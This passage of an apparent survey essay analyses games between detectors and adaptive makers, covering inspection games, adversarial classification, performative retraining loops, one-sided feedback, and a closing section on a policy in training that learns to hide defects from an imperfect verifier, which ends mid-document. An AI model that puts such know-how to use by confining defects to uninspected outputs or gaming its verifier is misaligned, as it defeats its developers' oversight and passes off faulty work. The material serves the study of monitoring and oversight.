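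| | Undetected rate, penalty 4 | Undetected rate, penalty 9 | Owner's cost per output, penalty 4 | Owner's cost per output, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 4% | 4.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed 15% inspection | 85% | 0% | 17.15 | 0.15 |
| Fixed 25% inspection | 0% | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the inspection rate cannot fall in response, a higher penalty deters defects as usual. It makes the 15% inspection rate enough to deter them, and the undetected rate drops from 85% to zero. At equilibrium, the same increase in the penalty slightly raised the undetected rate.

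The 25% rate is slightly higher than the owner needs. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that in a general game of this type, the best rate to commit to is the equilibrium inspection rate, which is 20% here. The maker is then indifferent, but any slightly higher rate would make it prefer correct work, so the owner can get essentially the same result at a cost of about 0.20 per output. The detector inspects as often as it did without commitment and the maker's average payoff is still zero, but the owner's cost falls by four-fifths because the maker no longer produces defects.

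Such a commitment is hard to keep. When the maker produces no defects, every inspection costs 1 and finds nothing. An owner who considers only the next output would save money by skipping its inspection, and the same is true of every later output. If the maker expects the owner to skip inspections, the announcement has no effect and both sides return to the equilibrium. The records don't help defend the inspection budget either, because they show zero defects caught whether the programme deters every defect or is pointless.

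One remedy is to take the decision away from the owner. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel, or a similar device with verifiable odds, to decide when to inspect. Patience can also work. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) studies a single long-term inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders. An inspector who takes future behaviour into account gets the same payoff as one who could make a binding promise, because keeping offences rare later makes inspecting now worthwhile.

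Commitment isn't always the better choice, however. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, consider enforcement that can repair harm as well as deter it. By committing first, an enforcer gives up the chance to wait and match its effort to the number of violations that have occurred.

A limited supply of inspections is also a problem if the maker can count them. Suppose the detector has one inspection for two outputs, the maker sees when it is used, and the maker's payoffs are again 1 for an undetected defect and −4 for a detected one. If the detector inspects the first output, the maker can safely fake the second. Under von Stengel's solution, the detector inspects the first output with probability 1/6 and otherwise saves the inspection for the second. Faking the first output then earns the maker 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 4, or 1/6. The maker also earns 1/6 by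 waiting and faking the second output only if the inspection has been used. If the detector commits to this plan, the maker waits, and one output in twelve is an undetected defect, even though the detector inspects half of all outputs. If the detector instead inspected each output independently with probability 25%, the maker would learn nothing by counting, and there would be no defects.

### When inspections make mistakes

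Now suppose that an inspection catches only half of the defects it examines, rather than all of them. The detector must then inspect 40% of outputs to give the maker the same 20% chance of being caught. Each inspection is also worth half as much to the owner, so the defect rate at equilibrium doubles to 10%. The undetected rate also doubles, to 10% × 80% = 8%.

In this range, the undetected rate is inversely proportional to accuracy. An inspection that catches a quarter of defects gives a rate of 16%. Avenhaus derives the condition for inspection to deter the maker at all. In the notation used here, an inspection must catch more than g/(g + f) of defects, or 20% in the example. If it catches only 15%, the maker profits from defects even when the detector inspects every output, and so makes every output defective. The owner's best response is still to inspect everything, and the undetected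 rate is 85%.

This matters most if the maker can choose between kinds of defect. Suppose inspection always catches visible defects but catches hidden ones only 10% of the time, and both are worth the same to the maker. Under full inspection, a hidden defect earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5, on average. The maker will therefore produce only hidden defects, however well the detector catches visible ones. To deter hidden defects, the owner would have to improve the inspection or raise the penalty above 9. The penalty matters here because the inspection rate is already at its maximum.

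Inspections can also do harm by raising false alarms. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, running an inspection is free, but a false alarm harms both sides. If the inspected state always obeys the treaty, inspections produce only false alarms, so the inspector would rather not inspect, and the state then has a reason to cheat. False alarms therefore have the same effect as the inspection cost in the simpler game, and some violations remain at equilibrium. As in the simpler game, violations disappear if the inspector can commit in advance, here by announcing how sensitive the check will be. A more sensitive check misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms, so the inspector's best choice is the least sensitive check that still makes violation unprofitable.

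### When a disguise weakens the attack

In the inspection game, every defect is worth the same amount. Spammers and fraudsters, however, can choose bolder attacks, which earn more but look less like ordinary behaviour. The spam model of Dalvi and colleagues, described in the first section, includes this trade-off, but each player adapts only once. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, look for the equilibrium instead.

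In their game, the defender sees how someone behaves and must decide whether to flag that person as an attacker. Ordinary users behave at random, with frequencies both sides know. An attacker chooses a behaviour, gains its value, and loses a fixed amount if flagged. The defender loses the value the attacker gains, recovers the fixed amount if it flags the attacker, and also loses from false alarms.

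An invented example shows what happens. Suppose that 20% of the people the defender sees are attackers, that detection costs an attacker 4, and that a false alarm costs the defender 2. Four behaviours are available, which would be worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an attacker. Dritsoula and colleagues' formulas give this equilibrium:

| Value to an attacker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary users | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
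| Share of attackers | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of being flagged | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The attacker uses three behaviours, worth 2, 3 and 4, and loses 4 whenever it is flagged. The defender never flags the first, flags the second a quarter of the time and flags the third half the time, so each earns the attacker 2 on average. These rates rise just fast enough to cancel the extra value of a bolder attack. The defender produces them by picking a threshold at random each time. It flags everything worth 3 or more a quarter of the time, only behaviour worth 4 another quarter of the time, and nothing the other half.

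Attackers imitate ordinary users, but only among the behaviours that benefit them most. In the two columns where the defender sometimes flags, attackers use each behaviour exactly twice as often as ordinary users do. The defender would gain by always flagging a behaviour that attackers used more often than that, and false alarms would make it a mistake to flag one they used less often.

In this example, 80% of attacks go undetected, and the undetected rate is 16% of everyone the defender sees. The example assumes a fixed number of attackers, so the equilibrium determines how serious the attacks are and which ones get through. A predictable threshold would do worse. If the defender always flagged behaviour worth 4 and only that behaviour, it would raise false alarms on 10% of ordinary users, the same share as under the random rule. But every attacker would switch to the behaviour worth 3 and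 never get caught, so the undetected rate would be 20% and each attacker would earn 3 instead of 2.

Two of the assumptions limit where this applies. The first is that the attacker keeps the value of an attack even if the defender detects it. This suits malicious apps that make money before a store removes them, but Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that it does not suit a spam filter, because a user never sees a blocked email. The second is that the penalty for being detected is the same for every attack. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) call this unreasonable for bank fraud and let the payoffs from detected and undetected attacks vary freely. They also allow for several types of attacker with different aims, where the defender knows only how likely each type is. The defender still randomises and can use thresholds,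 but on a more complicated score.

Moving first gains the defender little in these classification models, whereas it cut the owner's cost by four-fifths in the inspection game. At a 20% inspection rate, the maker in the inspection game is indifferent between correct and defective work, but each defect costs the detector's owner 16 on average. The owner therefore gains a lot by persuading the maker to do correct work. In the classification models, the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, so two attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, who gains nothing by influencing the choice between them.

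Planning for the attacker's response can still be far better than ignoring it. In *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020) built a committed detector for an attacker who smuggles data out of a network inside DNS queries, the requests computers send to look up web addresses. The attacker earns nothing if caught. In the simplest version of the game, where the defender sees exactly what the attacker does, the best rule limits the attacker's average gain from any attack to V. The defender inspects an attack worth R with probability 1 − V/R and ignores any attack worth less than V. If V is 2, the defender inspects 50% of attacks worth 4 and 80% of attacks worth 10. A lower V means more inspections and more false alarms, so the defender picks the lowest V that keeps false alarms within its limit.

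In practice, the attacker's traffic mixes with that of ordinary users, so Petrova and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the best rule. They compared it with four standard anomaly detectors on 20,000 real queries, limiting false alarms to 5%. A simulated attacker who knew the detector's rule could gain 85.83 on average against the best standard detector and 58.75 against the network, in units that roughly track the amount of data stolen. The attacker's best option against the network succeeded less often, about 40% of the time instead of 51%, and gained less when it succeeded, 146.69 instead of 167.17. The test used only three features of the traffic and no real attackers. It also estimated the best attack by sampling, so a cleverer attacker might have done better against any of the detectors.

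### When the maker is a model in training

Against a committed detector, a policy trained by gradient steps ends up behaving like a maker that calculates the odds of inspection, but it gets there more slowly. At a 25% inspection rate, defects earn an average reward of −0.25 and correct work earns 0, so training makes defects rarer. At 15%, defects earn an average of 0.25, so training makes them more common.

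The equilibrium is less secure because nothing in the training holds the defect rate at 5%. When the detector inspects exactly 20% of outputs, defects and correct work earn the same average reward, so the defect rate can drift, or the policy and the detector can cycle as each keeps adjusting to the other, which the next section covers.

With a KL penalty, the policy settles at a definite defect rate. Suppose it started with 30% defects and the penalty strength is β = 0.2. By the formula from the previous section, the policy settles at 5% defects if the detector inspects 28.4% of outputs. At that defect rate, the expected benefit of an inspection still equals its cost, so this is an equilibrium, with an undetected rate of 3.6%. The defect rate is the same as before because it still depends only on the detector's costs. The inspection rate is higher because the penalty pulls the policy back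 towards its initial 30% defect rate.

The game also assumes that the maker can produce correct work whenever it chooses. A student who cheats on an easy test could have answered honestly, but a policy may be unable to solve a problem. If it cannot get its defect rate below 12%, for example, deterrence has no further effect at that rate, and the problem is again ordinary quality control. An inspection then saves 2.4 and costs 1, so the owner should inspect everything. Perfect inspections would catch every defect.

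Perfect inspection is the assumption that fails most clearly in training. Human raters and reward models miss some kinds of defect almost every time. The accuracy condition does not hold for those defects, so more inspection of the same quality will not deter the maker from producing them.

The maker's payoffs are better known than in most inspection games, since the developer sets the rewards and penalties. A developer can also write the inspection rate into the training code, which makes commitment easier than it is for a police force. But the developer usually doesn't know L, the loss from a defect that reaches users. If the true loss is 100 and the developer assumes 20, the defect rate at equilibrium will be 5% instead of 1%.

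If the penalty is severe, rare inspections should be enough to deter a calculating maker. With a penalty of 99, the inspection rate need only be just above 1%. A policy, however, learns from the outputs it has sampled. If the detector inspects 2% of outputs, there is a 27% chance that it inspects none of the 64 defects in a batch that contains that many, and that training step will reinforce all of them. The average over many batches still favours correct work, but many training algorithms limit how much any single result can change the policy, so one large penalty may not make up for many small rewards.

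Finally, inspections deter defects only if the maker cannot predict what will be inspected. Munich's fare dodgers learned to recognise the inspectors, and training can produce a similar result even if the policy does not plan to evade inspection. Suppose a developer inspects 25% of outputs but always picks the longest ones. Training then penalises defects in long answers but rewards them in short ones, so the policy learns to confine its defects to short answers. If that goes far enough, every uninspected output is defective, and the undetected rate is 75%, even though inspecting 25% of outputs should have prevented all defects.

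## Does repeated retraining settle down?

The equilibria in the last section came from solving equations, which requires knowing both sides' payoffs. The owner of an adaptive detector usually works by trial instead, collecting recent data, refitting the detector, deploying it, and repeating once the maker has responded. Each version therefore learns from data that the previous version helped to shape. This process can settle, cycle or diverge, and even if it settles, the resulting detector may be poor.

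Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed the standard theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea back to work on economic forecasting from 1928.

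### A loop with one setting

Suppose spammers pad their messages with innocent words, and a filter has a single setting, θ, which is its estimate of the average padding. The more padding the filter allows for, the more the spammers add, so the average becomes m + εθ. Here m is the padding they would use anyway, and ε is the strength of their response. Retraining sets the estimate to the latest observed average:

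θ(next) = m + εθ

With m = 1 and ε = 0.5, a filter whose estimate starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. At 2, the average padding is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so retraining changes nothing. With ε = 1.2, the estimates go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 and keep growing. Each new estimate equals the average padding in the previous batch of mail, but spammers then raise the padding by more than the estimate rose.

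### When retraining converges

For detectors with many settings, Perdomo and colleagues use three quantities:

- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how strongly the data respond. If two versions of the detector differ by a distance d, the data they lead to differ by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting the amount of probability moved times how far it moves.
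- **Smoothness, β**, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. The loss is the error score that training minimises, and its slope shows which way to adjust the settings. Shifting either the data or the settings by d changes the slope by at most βd.
- **Strong convexity, γ**, is a minimum curvature. The loss must curve upwards at least as sharply as γθ²/2, so it has one clear minimum that a small change in the data cannot move far.

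If the detector changes by d, the data move by at most εd. That changes the slope by at most εβd, which moves the minimum by at most εβd/γ. Successive versions therefore get closer together if ε is below γ/β, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining then converges to a single point wherever it starts. For the squared error (y − θ)², β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the spam example. If εβ/γ is 0.5, seven rounds of retraining remove at least 99% of the initial distance to that point. If it is 0.9, that can take 44 rounds.

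*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails. If the loss has no curvature, even a very weak response can prevent convergence. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear, so its minimum is always at one end of the allowed range, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever.

Retraining can still converge when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model on 18,357 real records, with applicants altering three of their ten features in response. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants' response was weak and diverged when it was strong. Only one of the strengths they tried, ε = 0.01, met the condition, but retraining converged at other small values too.

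In the worst case, though, a better method would not help much. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that once ε is slightly above γ/β, finding even an approximate resting point can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. This holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly. The resting point is easy to calculate when there is only one setting, so the difficulty comes from interactions among many settings.

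### Settling in a poor place

A detector is at a *stable point* if retraining it on the data it generates produces the same detector. The *best point* is the detector with the lowest loss after the data have responded to it. Stable points correspond to the equilibria of the last section, and the best point corresponds to what a committed detector can achieve. In the inspection game, the undetected rate was 4% at equilibrium and essentially zero with commitment, so retraining can converge without reaching the best point.

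The two points coincide in the spam example, where the filter's estimate ends up exactly right. They differ in a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, simplified here. A forecaster puts the chance of heads at 0.5 + θ, and the forecast changes the true chance to 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true chance and has an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% raises the true chance to only 76.7%, so it is overconfident, but its error is lower, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more predictable. Repeated retraining would bring the forecast back to 75% and increase the error.

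Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best points lie close together if the data respond weakly enough to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the stable point can be the worst point, even when retraining is certain to converge. The paper's example is a formula, illustrated here with an invented case. A platform employs θ reviewers, at most ten, to handle users' reports of fraud. The net benefit is θz − θ²/2, where z is the value of the reports that each reviewer handles. Users report more when reports get attention, so z settles at 0.75θ.

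With ten reviewers, z is 7.5 and the net benefit is 25. On that data, the ideal team is 7.5 reviewers, with an expected benefit of 28.1. The platform cuts the team to that size, but users then report less and the actual benefit is 14.1. On the new data, the ideal team is 5.6 reviewers, with an expected benefit of 15.8, but the actual benefit after that cut is 7.9. Each cut looks like an improvement when judged by the latest data but lowers the actual benefit, and the cuts continue until there are no reviewers and no reports. This is the only stable point, and it has the lowest benefit of any team size.

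Here ε is 0.75 and γ/β is 1, so the convergence condition holds. In this family of examples, retraining leads to the worst point whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues recommend first estimating how the data respond to the detector and then choosing the settings with that response in mind, which amounts to building a committed detector.

### Chasing a defect between two places

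So far the settings could change gradually, but many checks are all-or-nothing, which makes it riskier to keep adjusting the detector to follow the maker. Suppose every output has one defect, in place A or place B, and the detector can check only one of them. Escaped defects are always discovered later, so the owner knows where each defect was. The detector checks wherever the last defect was.

If the maker moves the defect after each update, the undetected rate is 100%. After a defect in A, the detector checks A, but the next defect is in B. A detector that chooses between A and B by coin toss catches half of the defects whatever the maker does. It does better because the maker can't predict its choice, not because its rule is fixed. Always checking A is also a fixed rule, and a maker can beat it by always using B.

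Remembering more history does not solve the problem if the rule is still predictable. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) considers a learner that always picks the option with the best total record so far, facing an opponent that knows this rule. The learner scores zero, although sticking to either option would have scored about half. Hartline proves that such an opponent can hold the score of any learner that doesn't use randomness to zero.

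Chasing does work when the maker rarely moves the defect. If the maker leaves it in the same place for ten outputs at a time, the detector misses only the first of each ten and catches 90%, while the coin toss still catches half. If the maker moves the defect after every second output, both methods catch half.

### Learning without becoming predictable

One standard method combines learning with randomness. Each place starts with the same weight, and the detector multiplies a place's weight by slightly more than 1 whenever a defect turns up there. It then checks each place with a probability proportional to its weight. By Hartline's bound, the average catch rate of a well-tuned version over 10,000 outputs would be at most 1.7 percentage points below that of always checking the better place. If 80% of the defects were in A, the detector would catch at least 78.3% on average. One of the two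 places always holds at least half of the defects, so the detector would catch at least 48.3% on average against any maker.

The method achieves this by changing its weights slowly, which a maker that plans ahead may be able to exploit. Hartline describes a game in which an opponent can average at most 0 per round with any single strategy, but averages about 1 by switching strategies halfway through. The learner compares its options by their totals, so it relies on results from the first half for almost all of the second. A maker that switches like this gains nothing in the two-place example if all defects matter equally, because the detector still catches about half overall. But it could put trivial defects in A for months and then serious ones in B. Hartline shows that in games where both sides' payoffs are known, learners can prevent this kind of manipulation by judging each choice only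 on the rounds in which they made it.

Training on older data can also stop a detector from overreacting. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example that fits the two-place problem. Let θ be the chance that the detector checks B, and suppose the maker always puts the defect in the less-checked place, or in B if the two are equal. If retraining uses only the latest defect, θ goes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the detector catches nothing. If θ is instead the share of all past defects that were in B, it goes 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and approaches 1/2, which means choosing between the two places at random with equal probability.

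Farina and Perdomo prove a more general result that needs no assumption about how the data respond, so it does not require ε < γ/β. A learning method has *no regret* if its average loss eventually becomes no worse than that of the best single setting in hindsight. If the owner runs such a method and then picks at random among all the versions it produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable. However, the latest version may never settle, and a stable mixture can still be far from the best.

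*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that including data from earlier versions makes retraining converge on more problems, and faster. The one-line formula illustrates why this can help when the response is negative. With θ(next) = 1 − 1.2θ, retraining on only the latest data gives 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59, overshooting by more each time. Averaging over all past data gives 0, 1, 0.4, 0.44, 0.448, which approaches the stable point at 0.455. If the response is +1.2, θ keeps growing, and averaging only slows the growth. Old data also delay the detector's reaction when the maker has changed permanently.

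Detectors that learn at the same time can destabilise each other. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) studied multiple learners predicting the same outcome, which their predictions also influenced. Under some conditions all the learners converged to the best solution, but when they updated too aggressively, the system could become unstable and even mathematically chaotic.

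### Which side adapts to the other

As the first section explained, whether a detector is adaptive in practice depends on how quickly it updates relative to the maker. Zrnic and colleagues prove the stronger result that relative speed determines which side effectively moves first. A detector that updates much less often than the maker leads, and one that updates much more often follows. This is because the faster side has time to find its best reply between the slower side's updates, so the slower side does best to choose with that reply in mind, as a first mover would.

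Their proofs assume a large difference in speed and makers whose choices have no regret in the long run. If the detector leads, its loss must also be convex once the makers have responded, so that gradual improvement leads to the best point. A detector that follows can just retrain, but one that leads has to find its best point by trying slightly different settings and waiting for the makers to respond to each. With their method, the guaranteed limit on the leading detector's average shortfall halves only when the number of trials increases sixteenfold.

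In the inspection game with the costs used earlier, the detector does better by committing first, because this deters nearly all defects. If the maker commits first, it can keep its defect rate just under 5%, where inspections cost more than they save. The detector then inspects nothing, and the undetected rate is nearly 5%. Fast retraining would therefore be a mistake here, because the maker could rely on the detector to stop inspecting.

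When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, choosing second is never worse than choosing first. A detector that sees where the defect is before choosing a place to check will always catch it, but if it must announce a definite place first, the defect can always be put somewhere else. The advantage of choosing second disappears if both sides can randomise.

Zrnic and colleagues also found cases where both sides prefer the makers to lead. In one, a detector predicts quality from a feature that makers can inflate by up to a fixed amount. Suppose the true weight of the feature is 1 and the limit is 3. Their formulas then give:

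| | Detector leads | Makers lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of the feature | 3 | 1 |
| Weight the detector gives it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Detector's loss beyond unavoidable noise | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Makers' gain in score | 0.3 | 0.5 |

When the detector leads, its weight is already in place, so makers inflate the feature as much as they can. To allow for this, the detector gives the feature little weight. When makers lead, they hold back because more inflation would make the detector give the feature less weight. The size of this benefit depends on a simplified model in which all makers inflate the feature equally and the detector has no constant term. With a constant term, the detector could subtract the inflation and lose nothing.

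A second case is closer to spam filtering because only the makers of bad outputs manipulate their features. There too, neither side did worse when the makers led, and in some simulations both did better. The difference vanished when makers could manipulate only a little or when 90% of the cases were genuine.

### Cycles

If neither side is much faster, each may keep reacting to the other's last move. Suppose the two sides in the inspection game take turns switching completely to the best response to the other's current behaviour. They then cycle through the four combinations of all or no inspections and all or no defects. The undetected rate is 100% when there are only defects and no inspections, and zero in the other three stages. If the stages last equally long, the average rate is 25%, compared with 4% at equilibrium.

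Repeated retraining can cycle even when a good, stable solution exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) examines a common way of making classifiers resist attack, in which the classifier and a simulated attacker take turns responding to each other. This process may never converge, even in a simple setting that has an equilibrium where the classifier uses no feature the attacker can exploit. The paper also studies an alternative that builds the attacker's best response into the classifier's loss from the start, which leaves an ordinary minimisation problem.

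*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) describes a slower kind of cycle in a model of bank lending. Moderate banks accept applicants who fake their qualifications. Strict banks reject them, but also reject good applicants who have not improved their applications further. If strict banks also tell rejected applicants how to qualify, the population can cycle indefinitely. Faking spreads while most banks are moderate, then banks become stricter and unqualified applicants start to improve honestly. Banks then become moderate again because strict banks lose good customers.

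With the payoffs from the paper's baseline example, the cycles centre on a point where 92% of banks are moderate and 20% of unqualified applicants fake. As in the inspection game, the amount of faking depends on the banks' payoffs, not the applicants'. Most starting points lead instead to a state where all applicants pay to improve, including those who were already good enough.

Couto and colleagues also found that faster retraining by the banks can lead to a state where faking prevails, whereas Zrnic and colleagues found that fast retraining can benefit both sides. In the model by Zrnic and colleagues, makers hold back because they anticipate the detector's reaction, but in the lending model, both sides gradually adopt whatever currently has an above-average payoff, so the prospect of a quick reaction does not deter applicants.

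## What information does a detector need in order to learn?

The last section assumed that the owner always found out about missed defects. In practice, owners usually investigate the outputs that the detector rejects and use the ones it accepts. A missed defect then leaves the same record as a correct output, so the detector can't learn from it during ordinary operation.

A detector can even learn the wrong thing from ordinary operation. Suppose a detector has judged 700 correct outputs and 100 hidden defects, and accepted all the correct outputs and 90 of the defects. If its owner retrains it on its own past verdicts, the training data will label those 90 defects as good work and only the other 10 as bad. The new detector will learn that outputs like these defects are fine nine times out of ten. The owner could retrain it this way every night on fresh outputs and never correct the error.

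### Feedback on only one verdict

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gave this problem its standard form. A learner must accept or reject each apple in a series, and it finds out whether an apple was good only by accepting it. If it wrongly rejects every apple of some variety, it never gets the feedback that would correct the mistake.

Whether a detector gets feedback from accepting an output or from rejecting it depends on the process. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a spam filter. Users read the mail it lets through but often don't check what it blocks, so it can learn about the spam it missed but not about the good mail it rejected. A test suite has the opposite problem, because programmers investigate failures and leave passing programs alone. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the rest of this discussion uses the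 second, where the detector either checks an output closely and learns the truth, or accepts it and learns nothing.

The solution is to check some outputs that the detector would otherwise accept. Suppose a detector with full feedback would miss M defects before it learned to catch them all, and it has to judge T outputs. If it checks only a random share ε of the outputs it would have accepted, it misses about 1/ε defects for each one it learns from, or M/ε in total. It also makes up to εT unnecessary checks. The sum of missed defects and unnecessary checks is smallest when ε = √(M/T), where it equals 2√(TM).

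Long and colleagues proved a general bound of this form. As Raman and colleagues restate it, any deterministic learner that makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses with full feedback can be converted into one that makes at most M₊ + 2√(TM₋) expected mistakes over T outputs with one-sided feedback. With 5 false alarms and 4 misses, the limit over 10,000 outputs rises from 9 mistakes to 405. Over a million outputs it is 4,005, so the limit on the share of outputs judged wrongly falls from about 4% to 0.4%, and the detector still learns, but much more slowly than with full feedback.

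How much harder the task becomes depends on what the detector is looking for. If exactly one of infinitely many kinds of output is defective, a detector with full feedback can accept everything until it misses one defect, and from then on it knows what to reject. If it gets feedback only on the outputs it checks, its mistakes must grow at least in proportion to √T. But if exactly one kind is correct, then even with this limited feedback the detector can check everything until the correct kind first appears, and that check will be its only mistake. Raman and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable number of mistakes always stays constant, grows with √T or grows with T. With full feedback, it either stays constant or grows with T.

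These results assume that some rule available to the detector judges every output correctly. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that, under this assumption, the detector does not need to choose its checks at random, although most earlier methods did. It still needs to check some outputs, and *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the choice of when to check as a trade-off between accuracy now and information for later. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the detector can also choose which output to judge next, as an auditor with a backlog might, but it still gets no feedback after one of its two verdicts.

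### Records shaped by earlier decisions

One-sided feedback also makes it hard to compare a new detector with an old one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. The court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases them, so a model that would have released a detained defendant can't be scored on that case. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine and finance, where the data for evaluating a new AI system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

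*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a partial solution called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge with similar cases might release 80. Researchers start with the 90 whom the lenient judge released and treat the 10 with the highest predicted risk as if the model had detained them. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so researchers can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judge's 80. They cannot use this method to learn about defendants whom every judge would detain.

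Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of case. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that such corrections often fail when past decisions determined which cases were labelled, even if the decision-makers had no information that the data lack. If those decisions never produced a label for some kind of case, there is nothing to give more weight to. Likewise, a detector's owner has no labels for any kind of defect that the detector always accepts.

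### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method based on the training record can guarantee finding signs of accepted defects, such as a sudden change in the policy's behaviour. Their record contains every prompt, output and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. The verifier never changes and accepts all correct work, so every rejected output is defective. However, the verdicts are compatible with any labelling of the accepted outputs as correct or defective.

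They first show that it is impossible to tell from the record whether the verifier has accepted any defects. Suppose two training runs have the same verifier, initial policy and random choices, but all accepted outputs are correct in one run and some are defective in the other. The first prompt is the same, so the policy gives the same output, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. Each later step also starts from identical policies, so the two runs produce the same record. An alarm based on the record that goes off in 90% of runs with accepted defects will therefore also go off in 90% of otherwise identical runs without any.

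Knowing that defects exist isn't enough to identify which outputs are defective. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of output, A and B. In one world A is correct and B is defective, and in the other the reverse is true. Both worlds contain accepted defects and produce the same record, so a monitor classifies any given output the same way in both, and is right in only one. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so its error rate must be at least 50% in at least one of them.

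The same reversal means that no remedy based only on the record is guaranteed to work. Moya and colleagues define *selective control* as lowering the undetected rate without lowering the share of correct work. A controller that uses only the record makes the same adjustment in both worlds. If it makes B rarer and A more common, it removes defects in the first world and correct work in the second.

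This limit also applies to the KL penalty, which restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues show that if the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is K, the undetected rate can change by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, a rate that began at 10% cannot exceed 20%.

They also tested a penalty that discourages the policy from settling where small changes in its parameters would greatly change its reward. In a small simulation, they judged each run under two opposite labellings of the accepted outputs. With no penalty, training achieved selective control at every recorded moment under one labelling and never under the other. With the strongest penalty, it never achieved selective control under the first labelling and did so less than a quarter of the time under the second. With a moderate penalty, it failed under both. Tuning the penalty changed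 which labelling benefited, and they could not tell from the record which labelling was true.

These results concern guarantees, so they don't imply that every monitor fails. An engineer who sees that a program returns stored answers to the test inputs knows that it is wrong, because the engineer knows what the program is supposed to do. That knowledge rules out the labellings in which the program is correct. A monitor that correctly understands the task can therefore do better than these results suggest.

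### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit shows whether an accepted output is correct, which the detector's verdicts can't establish. The simplest way to use this information is to train the model, at each step, to produce audited defects less often. Because the model's outputs share parameters, this can also make correct outputs rarer.

Moya and colleagues therefore propose *projected audit correction*, which removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. If the policy is a point on a map, moving east raises acceptance fastest and moving north-east raises the undetected rate fastest. A push directly away from the defects would go south-west and lower acceptance. The corrected push goes due south, which still reduces defects but leaves acceptance unchanged. Since every accepted output is either correct or defective, accepted correct outputs increase by exactly as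 much as accepted defects decrease.

In symbols, let g be the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest and h the direction that raises the undetected rate fastest. The correction is

−λ × [h − (g · h ÷ |g|²) × g]

where λ sets its strength. If S is the squared length of the part in brackets, the correction slows the growth of the undetected rate by λS and speeds up the growth of correct work by the same amount. The undetected rate falls if λS is greater than g · h, which is how fast ordinary training would raise it.

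The theorem behind this method has three conditions. The probabilities of correct work and accepted defects must change smoothly and stay above zero. The audits must cover every accepted defect that the policy has any chance of producing during the period. And the correction must stay strong enough, meaning that S divided by the acceptance rate must be at least κ times the escaped share, for some positive constant κ. The escaped share q then has an upper limit at time t:

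q(t) ≤ q(0) × exp(−λκt) + D/(4λκ) × [1 − exp(−λκt)]

D is an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training favours accepted defects over correct work. If the escaped share starts at 50%, with λκ = 1 and D = 0.2, the upper limit on that share falls to 7.2% by time 3 and eventually to 5%. Doubling λκ halves the eventual limit.

The coverage condition is very hard to meet, since a developer who met it would already know about every accepted defect the policy could produce. Partial coverage can also work if moving the policy away from the audited defects also reduces the others. When audits are random, a developer can divide each defect's contribution by the chance that it was audited, so that the correction has the right direction on average. Outputs with no chance of an audit still contribute nothing, and rare audits make individual corrections vary widely. It also matters that the verifier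 accepts all correct outputs, because if it rejects some, the undetected rate can fall without total correctness rising.

### How well the correction worked

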